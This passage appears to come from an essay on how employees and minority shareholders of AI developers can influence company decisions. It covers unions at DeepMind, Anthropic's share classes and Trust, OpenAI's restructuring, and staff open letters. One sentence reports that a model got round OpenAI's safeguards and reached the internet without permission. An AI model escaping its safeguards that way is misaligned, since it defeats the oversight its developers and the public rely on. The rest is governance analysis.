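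If Freeman and Medoff were right, union members should quit less often than other workers on the same pay. Freeman had already found this in 1980, but union jobs also often come with better pensions, seniority rights and protection from dismissal. Members may stay to keep these benefits, whether or not anyone listens to them.

In 2002, Rosemary Batt, Alexander Colvin and Jeffrey Keefe tried to separate the two explanations by studying American telecommunications workplaces and taking account of pay and many personnel policies. Unionised workplaces still had lower quit rates, as did those where staff took part in problem-solving groups. Complaint procedures that employers ran without a union made no significant difference. This is discouraging for AI developers, because nearly all their channels are run by the employer without a union.

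Boris Hirsch, Thorsten Schank and Claus Schnabel found in 2010 that fewer people leave German workplaces that have works councils, but they saw a clear effect of voice only among recent hires. For other staff, better terms of employment seemed to explain the lower turnover. Giving workers board seats doesn't appear to reduce departures. In a 1994 comparison, about 9.5% of workers left corporations without worker directors each year, and the rate was practically the same in corporations that had them. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer also found no effect on voluntary departures in Finland.

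Unions therefore seem to reduce quitting, though perhaps as much by making jobs better as by making managers listen. Lower turnover doesn't necessarily help safety, because a safety researcher who stays because her job has become more comfortable can less credibly threaten to resign. A union makes up for this by letting staff stop work together without resigning, so none of them has to give up unvested shares.

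### Asking staff what they think

Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham ran what they describe as the first experimental test of Hirschman's idea in a real workplace. They studied Indian garment factories just after a pay rise that had disappointed many workers. They chose some workers at random for an anonymous survey about their job conditions, supervisors and satisfaction. Over the following months, these workers quit less and missed fewer days than those who weren't chosen. The difference was largest among the workers most disappointed by the pay rise.

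Workers were chosen at random to take the survey, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that listen with companies that don't. The survey kept more of its participants at work, even though it didn't get them a bigger pay rise. The uncomfortable implication is that an AI developer could use surveys and open meetings to keep researchers who object to a decision, without changing the decision. But garment workers and AI researchers have very different alternatives, and a researcher worried about a catastrophe may be harder to placate than someone disappointed with a pay rise.

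Giving staff a say can also change how work gets done. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) cites a study of 30,000 US manufacturers, which found that workplaces with worker voice had a 16% higher "productivity surplus". It also cites an analysis of 555 cases in which employees spoke up through a formal suggestion system. Managers treated warnings about problems as more urgent than new ideas, and they acted on 83% of the urgent cases, compared with 71% on average. Employers clearly can listen to staff, but these suggestions were meant to make the organisation work better, and a request to delay a profitable product is much harder for an employer to accept.

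Tamme and Levin have proposed a trial with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm but have not published any results. They were due to present the plan at a conference in Berlin in October 2026. Some consultants would have no structured way to give feedback, some would have surveys and a human coach, and the rest would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. Tamme and Levin expect that the AI might collect more useful suggestions but leave people feeling less heard.

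The trial would be the first of its kind among highly paid professionals, who resemble AI researchers more than garment workers do. But its main measure of success is a performance rating that draws on the views of supervisors and clients, so a consultant who rightly objected to a client's conduct might well get a lower rating.

### Hotlines and formal dissent

Most large companies have a hotline for reporting misconduct. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from US listed companies, which they obtained from a firm that runs such hotlines. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less money paid in settlements over the next three years. A rise in calls is therefore not necessarily a sign that something is wrong, though managers may take it as one.

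Companies with more hotline reports may face fewer lawsuits because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. It may also be that well-run companies have both fewer lawsuits and staff who trust the hotline. Stubben and Welch can't fully rule that out, because hotlines weren't assigned at random. Under either explanation, an unused hotline is not a good sign about a developer. The study is less informative about dangers that break no law, because a risky model may not lead to a lawsuit until it has hurt someone.

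Some government bodies have channels for staff who think a policy is wrong even though nobody has broken a rule. The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat can send a message directly to the department's policy planning office without going through her superiors. The office passes it to senior officials and normally has to send a substantive reply within 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation.

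These messages reach senior officials but seldom change policy. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by his staff against American silence over mass killings in what was then East Pakistan. President Nixon kept his policy and had Blood recalled. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Their message reached the Secretary of State, and Kabul fell about a month later.

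About a thousand US diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017. His spokesman replied that they should get with the programme or go. In Hirschman's terms, the White House responded to voice by offering exit. An AI developer can fairly easily copy the State Department's promise to reply to dissent, but that promise does not make leaders want to hear it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear reactors, has a procedure closer to what an AI safety researcher would need. An employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical question can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a panel of three people who had no part in the decision, including one from a list the employee suggests. The panel writes a report on the question, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. She can also ask the agency to publish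 the file.

Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one of these opinions in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner had shown that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a detailed answer from people who understood the question, which most dissenters don't get. But the plant kept running while the agency considered his case, so if he was right, an earthquake could have damaged the reactors before he got that answer.

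The agency has a faster procedure, called non-concurrence, for decisions it has not yet made. If a manager asks an employee to approve a document that she thinks is wrong, she can refuse and attach her reasons, which stay with the document until it reaches the person who signs it. At an AI developer, a tester could do the same with the safety report for a new model, and the process would fit a six-week schedule. The executive could still release the model but could not claim later that nobody had objected.

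Even a well-designed procedure doesn't remove the fear of using it. In a 2018 study for the commission, staff described colleagues who believed that raising differing views had damaged their careers. The commission's managers also have less to lose than a company's managers would by admitting that a critic is right, because the commission exists to keep reactors safe and does not sell electricity.

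### Unions at AI developers

No leading AI developer recognises a union for its research staff. American technology workers rarely join unions, partly because they are well paid and often own shares. About 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). US law also limits what a union could achieve, since employers generally don't have to negotiate over basic business decisions such as which products to sell.

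Google employees in the US formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not recognise the union, so it doesn't have to negotiate with it. The union can still organise campaigns and support its members. It also accepts contractors and has won some agreements for them. But contractors are easy to let go. In 2023 a group of contractors who worked on YouTube Music through an agency voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Google refused to bargain, saying the agency was their employer, and the workers lost their jobs the next year when the contract ended.

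The most advanced attempt to unionise an AI developer's own staff is at Google DeepMind in London. It began in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Staff turned to a union after ordinary voice had failed. Hundreds of employees signed petitions about military uses of their work, but one developer told The National that management ignored them and gave "non-answers" at staff meetings (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

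In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. Many headlines made this sound like a vote of the whole workforce, but Fortune (2026) points out that only union members took part. The organisers' demands, as Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists them, were:

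- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons

The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them voluntarily. Google declined, but offered to meet them through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks fail, the unions can go to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union.

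They did so on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The unions want to represent about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, although Steinhorn says 1,200.

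The committee has to decide whether the unions have enough support for a ballot. If it orders one, a simple majority of those who vote would decide the outcome, and Google would have to accept it. Organisers expect the ballot in the coming months. As of early December, the committee is not known to have ruled or set a date.

Other recent cases suggest that the unions could still lose. Staff at the video game company Rockstar's UK offices voted in November on whether to recognise a union, and 75.3% voted against on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The process can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at a single Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee refused the application just over a year later in its *Recognition Decision* (2026).

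### What a union at DeepMind could negotiate

Even if the unions win, British law would only require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and wider subjects would need the company's agreement. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside the talks, and Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind is now relying on this argument. The staff could therefore win a legal right to bargain but still have no say over the military contracts that made them want a union.

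The right to refuse a project may be the most achievable of their demands, because it concerns an individual's own duties more than the company's strategy. It could also help safety. If engineers had this right and enough of them refused to work on a model whose tests had been skipped, management would have to run the tests or find other engineers. A company might still prefer to give the right only to people it could easily replace.

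Recognition would also make it easier to organise a strike. Some DeepMind staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. British law protects strikes over matters such as terms of employment and the allocation of work. A strike for a contractual right to refuse projects would probably be protected, but one aimed purely at ending a military contract might not be, and strikers could then lose their protection from dismissal.

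The organisers think they have more leverage than most workers because they are scarce. Sofia Liguori, one of Steinhorn's sources and a researcher who resigned over military contracts, argues that developers can't withstand strikes because AI systems need continuous maintenance. Belfield made a similar point about technology companies in 2020. Steinhorn sympathises with the organisers and spoke mainly to supporters, so her account probably overstates their leverage.

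Liguori took part in the union effort before she left. When she resigned, she published her employment contract, which banned her for life from criticising DeepMind. The company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff, according to Steinhorn. Employees who remain believe the bad publicity has made management more careful with the organisers. If they are right, her exit strengthened the voice of her remaining colleagues, much as departures from East Germany did in 1989.

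Unions are also gaining easier access to other technology staff in Britain. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that in November 2026 Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, talk to its UK employees. According to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, the agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind. Prospect has a similar agreement with Meta. Google said it signed to comply with a new employment law. Prospect can now hold meetings and recruit members in Google's offices, but Google still doesn't have to negotiate with it.

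The DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy them. So far their campaign has been about military use, not testing or safety frameworks. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States worry more about the risk to humanity than about military contracts, and thought this might be enough to start a union movement there. The same person said that some Anthropic employees are already interested in organising, partly because they worry about changes in corporate governance that would concentrate power.

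## What can minority shareholders and staff who own shares do?

Staff at the leading American AI developers have no seats on the board and no recognised union, but many own shares in their company. Shares usually come with votes, some rights to information and some protection from controlling owners. These protections exist mainly to stop controlling owners from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense. They are less useful to a researcher who thinks the company is rushing a dangerous model to market, because the rush may also raise the value of her shares.

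### Getting out

An unhappy shareholder's simplest option is to sell. If many sell at once, the share price falls, which may worry executives who own a lot of stock. But one employee who sells $2 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion won't move the price, and the buyer may care less about safety than she did. Quitting her job as a researcher might hurt the company more than selling her shares. If the company is unlisted, she may have to wait for a company-run sale before she can sell.

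Large investors in private companies often negotiate a tag-along right, which lets them join another shareholder's sale. If a founder finds a buyer for his shares, the investor can sell a proportionate part of hers on the same terms. The right helps only when someone else is selling, and ordinary staff seldom have it. Their stock agreements are more likely to contain a drag-along clause, which forces them to sell when the main owners accept an offer for the whole company.

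Appraisal lets shareholders who did not vote for a merger be paid what a judge decides their shares were worth. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated, provides this right. Suppose a developer sells itself to a less careful rival for $80 a share, and a judge later values the shares at $95. The dissenter gets $95 a share, but the sale still stands. The judge could also value the shares at less than $80. Appraisal is generally unavailable when shareholders swap one listed stock for another, because they can sell on the market instead. It also doesn't apply when a company cuts its testing or rewrites its safety framework.

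### Objecting as an owner

Investors can negotiate a veto for their class of shares over decisions such as a sale of the company. Delaware law also gives each class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, but courts interpret those rights narrowly. When Snap and Fox changed their charters to shield executives from some lawsuits, holders of non-voting shares argued that they should have had a class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2024 because the right to sue executives was not specific to their class. A share class could in theory have a veto over the release of a model, but there is no public sign that any leading developer has created one.

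Shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can inspect company records. A researcher who owns shares and suspects that the directors never discussed a failed safety test could ask for the minutes. But in 2025 Delaware largely limited this right to formal documents, which makes it much harder to get executives' emails. Many start-ups also ask staff to waive this right when they accept equity.

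Finally, a shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who had nothing personal to gain from it. A shareholder can sometimes more easily argue that the directors made no attempt to oversee a serious danger. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no system for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

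An AI developer's board could face the same claim if it never asked about the safety of the company's models, though in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases people had already died. A board can protect itself fairly easily by setting up a committee and reading its reports. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A shareholder would probably have to show that the directors knowingly ignored warnings, so a memo from worried staff to the board could become important evidence years later.

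### Shares with neither exit nor voice

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
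|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One vote per share |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters |

In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve voting control for its founders, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Shareholders who agreed gave up most of their influence over later votes.

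Suppose an Anthropic engineer has $3 million of vested Class A shares and wants shareholders to demand longer safety tests. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes. Financial Express reports that each of the seven co-founders personally holds 1.6% of the total vote, or 11.2% between them, which leaves less than 39% for everyone else. The engineer would lose even if every other employee and every outside investor voted with her.

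She also can't sell her whole stake quickly. She could sell shares worth $300,000 on the first day, but she has to follow the company's timetable for the other $2.7 million. While she waits to sell the rest, she can't win a vote with her shares.

Shareholders' votes might occasionally matter if the founders disagree. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Worker directors in Germany are in a similar position to these shareholders.

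The employees' Class E shares are more unusual. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, so early employees with large holdings could have many votes while a new safety tester has hardly any. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a real say in its governance, but they can use it, with the founders, to override the body meant to protect the public.

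Weak shareholder rights may still be good for safety. Most investors probably bought Anthropic's shares to make money, and if they had control they might push for faster releases. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as needed to make sure models are safe, and said the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Founder control makes that promise easier to keep, but it also means other shareholders can't vote him out if he breaks it.

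### Who can enforce a public purpose?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. The directors of an ordinary company are supposed to serve its shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

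However, only shareholders, not humanity at large, can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to own enough stock on the day they sue. In an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they must together own either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

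| At a valuation of $1 trillion | Unlisted | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares needed to sue | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Part of the company | 2% | 0.0002% |
| Number of employees needed, if each owns $5 million | 4,000 | 1 |

Listing lowers the threshold from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares, a reduction by a factor of about ten thousand at Anthropic's offer price. Two percent of Anthropic would be roughly 265 million shares, more than any of its co-founders owns, while $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had 153,960 shares outright in September, according to Financial Express. At the offer price they are worth $12.8 million, six times the threshold, without counting his options.

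The employee in the earlier example, with $1.44 million of vested stock after three years, would need a colleague to join her to sue. If her shares had grown in value as Anthropic's did in the year before its listing, she would have about $6.8 million and could sue alone. Her unvested shares wouldn't count. She could still sue after resigning or being fired, even if the company cut off her access to information, as long as she kept her vested shares.

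At OpenAI, which has not listed, she would need far more support. The 2% stake needed to sue is worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Even if her colleagues each held $10 million in shares, about 1,700 of them would have to join her. OpenAI's listing, when it comes, would remove that obstacle.

A shareholder who can sue would still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. If the board cut a model's testing from six weeks to one after reading the evidence and discussing the danger to the public, a judge would probably accept the decision. The employee would have a better case if the minutes showed that the directors had considered only lost revenue. Even then, she would probably get a court order at most, because charters usually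 protect directors from paying damages for poor judgment. Delaware courts have decided few cases about the duty, so nobody can be sure how much they would require of directors.

The lower threshold also helps people who want less caution. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests too, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that they had neglected profits by delaying a model. Anthropic has prepared for this by warning investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The fund would face the same difficulty as the employee, because a judge would probably accept a decision to delay or release a model if the board had considered it properly.

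### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's job is to choose directors who will take Anthropic's public purpose seriously. It has five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders cannot elect those four even with their 50.1%. The Trust cannot fire Amodei or delay a model itself, but it can replace directors until a majority is willing to.

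The Trust acquired this power in stages. Its original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, let it elect more directors over time. Stockholders always had some power to change the arrangement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, examined the charter before the listing and found that a large enough stockholder vote could modify the Trust. The post still raised the concern that the Trust might be powerless. If founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees, the new structure adds a different reason for that concern.

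Staff can't vote on who becomes a trustee or force the trustees to act on a complaint. Under the original trust agreement, the company could enforce the trustees' duties, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A single employee was very unlikely to qualify. She could write to the trustees, who might well listen, but the published terms don't require them to reply.

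Public shareholders may gain influence as founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which the Class F share lapses. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the employees' Class E shares lapse with it. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust could keep its board majority, and because directors would serve staggered three-year terms, shareholders would need several years to replace all the directors they elect.

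### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

A charity, rather than a trust, oversees OpenAI's business. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The non-profit controlled this company and was entitled to any profits above the caps. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control.

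Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued OpenAI. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while his case went on. The next month, twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief supporting his case. They argued that ending the non-profit's control would violate OpenAI's mission. They also said the company had used its structure to recruit staff and had repeatedly told them the non-profit's control was critical.

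Former staff usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. That is the job of a state attorney general. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Later in April, an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, from a group including about ten former employees, urged both to stop the plan. A coalition of California charities was also pressing for action.

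OpenAI gave way in May 2025 and said the non-profit would keep control. It attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. We can't say how much the former employees contributed. They supplied evidence about what OpenAI had promised its recruits, but the attorneys general had the legal power to make the restructuring very difficult, which in the game's terms is the penalty that the former employees could not impose themselves.

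OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions with the attorneys general. The main ones were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
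- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- The attorneys general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The condition on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let directors weigh a model's danger against its revenue. The committee can also stop a model that the safety framework permits, a power the researcher in the six-week example would want someone to have. But the Foundation and the company began with nearly the same directors, so the people supervising the company were mostly supervising themselves. The requirement for two separate directors only partly fixes this problem.

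The former employees got only part of what they wanted. The Foundation kept control, but it gave up its claim to all profits above the limits. In exchange, it received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose steeply enough. Investors' profits are no longer limited, so investors have more to lose from a delayed release.

Staff and small shareholders have no vote in the Foundation, and they can't make its committee halt a model. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 could send the committee a letter, but the committee had no duty to do what they asked. An employee who sees OpenAI breaking the conditions can report it to California's attorney general, as the company's policy allows. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general has comparable power over its governance. Anyone who wants a court to enforce Anthropic's public purpose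 has to own the shares.

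## When has staff pressure changed what an AI developer did?

OpenAI's former employees and others pressed it over its restructuring. Most cases of staff pressure on AI developers are similar in that the company changes course, several groups claim credit, and the executives give their own reason.

### A test of influence

Five questions help to judge how much the staff contributed:

- What did they ask for?
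- How many people asked, and how senior were they?
- What did the company do next?
- What else could explain it, such as a security incident, public anger or the prospect of regulation?
- Did the change last?

Other explanations are hard to rule out, because a single security incident can alarm staff, customers and lawmakers in the same week. But if a company refuses one request and grants a similar one, whatever differed between the two cases may be the cause. If it made the change before staff asked, their request can't have caused it. The company's own explanation is some evidence, but executives have a reason to deny giving in to a petition, since admitting it would invite another. Staff may exaggerate their influence to encourage more petitions.

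The test also misses any plan that executives drop because they expect resignations, since nobody then has to protest.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter the next month, according to Belfield. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Management defended the contract at first, and several employees resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

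This is the clearest recorded case of staff pressure succeeding. Staff made a specific request, and within about two months Google had done most of what they asked. No security incident or new law explains Google's decision. Academics and newspapers also criticised the contract, but much of their criticism came after the staff protest.

Google also had little to lose by giving way. It told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that executives hoped for much more. If it refused, it risked losing engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire. In the exit-voice game, Google's dependence on these engineers (L) was larger than its gain from ignoring them (B).

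Staff deserve less credit for what Google did next. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. It later abandoned Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after another staff letter, but members of Congress and human rights groups had also attacked that project. Two employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter complained that opposing bad projects one at a time was unsustainable.

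The weapons pledge lasted almost seven years, until Google removed it from its public website in February 2025. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the Fortune reporter, who shares her surname, that management had learned from the episode. It closed many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

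The 2018 letter therefore changed Google's policy, but gave staff no way to stop the company from changing it back.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon was demanding that AI developers allow any lawful military use of their models. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their own leaders to stand with Anthropic and keep refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

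Most of the early signatories worked at Google. The Decoder counted 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and the total soon passed 200, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatories by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already spoken up for Anthropic's position.

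OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract that allowed all lawful uses. Some of its staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. Sam Altman then apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

In April, more than 600 Google employees, including some from DeepMind, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to Quartz (2026). They argued that nobody at Google could see how the military was using the technology on a classified network. Google signed its contract with the military and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. By May the letter had about a thousand signatures, and the contract was still in place. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months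 trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto any use of its models and had agreed to modify safety filters when the government asked.

OpenAI made some concessions and Google made none, even though Google had more signatories. One likely reason is public anger. OpenAI's deal was in the news for weeks, and ChatGPT users can easily cancel. Google's deal drew less attention, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees hadn't heard of it. But OpenAI is also smaller and probably depends more on each of its researchers, so the comparison can't establish that public anger made the difference.

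OpenAI's concession may be modest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

Comparing Google in 2026 with Google in 2018 is more instructive, because the company and the kind of request were the same. Fewer people signed in 2026, and layoffs across the industry had made engineers easier to replace. Google also had more to lose by giving way, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms and a refusal would have left it exposed. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In the game's terms, L had fallen and B had risen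 since Maven.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals also signed a court brief supporting its legal challenge to the Pentagon. According to Curi, researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. These researchers were pushing for the position management had already taken in public, which is much easier than getting executives to reverse a decision.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

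On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They believed that AI systems might soon do much of the work of designing their successors, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI progress (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

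A copy of the signatory list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees two months later, so roughly a tenth of its staff had signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) puts the count at 1,224 within a day or so, and Willison gives 1,324. The count later reached 1,386.

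This letter had more senior support than any other staff letter on safety. Dario Amodei signed it, along with several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A statement with these signatures is hard to count as pressure on management. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The signatories also didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted a pause to be possible later but did not want one now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that no developer could realistically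 slow down alone. In effect, staff and executives were lobbying the government together. The signatories had no threat to carry out if the government refused, unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 unless the board restored Altman.

OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer, but mainly because of a security incident. It had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the statement, and Altman said the breach had forced the pause. Two employees had earlier warned about poor monitoring, but OpenAI evidently paused only because of the attack. In September, it again delayed training its most powerful models, after another model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

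Incidents also add to staff pressure. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several developers met to discuss what to do, according to nine people who spoke to the New York Times (its report appears in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Many of them agreed that AI was advancing too quickly. After that, the effects of the incident and of staff pressure are hard to separate, because executives were hearing about the incident from both the press and their own researchers.

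"Pacing the Frontier" may have mattered more because it let staff see how many of their colleagues agreed with them. A researcher at OpenAI who had kept her worries to herself could now see that 330 people at the company had signed. People are more willing to speak if they know that others will. Executives who signed also endorsed the view that the world might need to slow down, which makes it awkward for them to call an employee alarmist for repeating it.

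Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of Anthropic had signed the same statement publicly. Some may have wanted privacy, but others probably feared consequences from a future employer or the government.

Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, but President Trump rejected it, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

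### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in a long social media post in the second week of September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his argument. Coxon thought neither company was behaving responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt locked in a race they had to win because nobody else would be as careful.

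Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that his first equity would have vested after six. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. His post had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview.

People find a costly exit convincing because someone insincere would usually avoid the cost. The size of Coxon's grant isn't public, but if it vested at $40,000 a month, like the one in the earlier example, he would have received $240,000 by staying another two months, including $160,000 for work he had already done. Someone who mainly wanted attention could have collected the money and published the same post in November.

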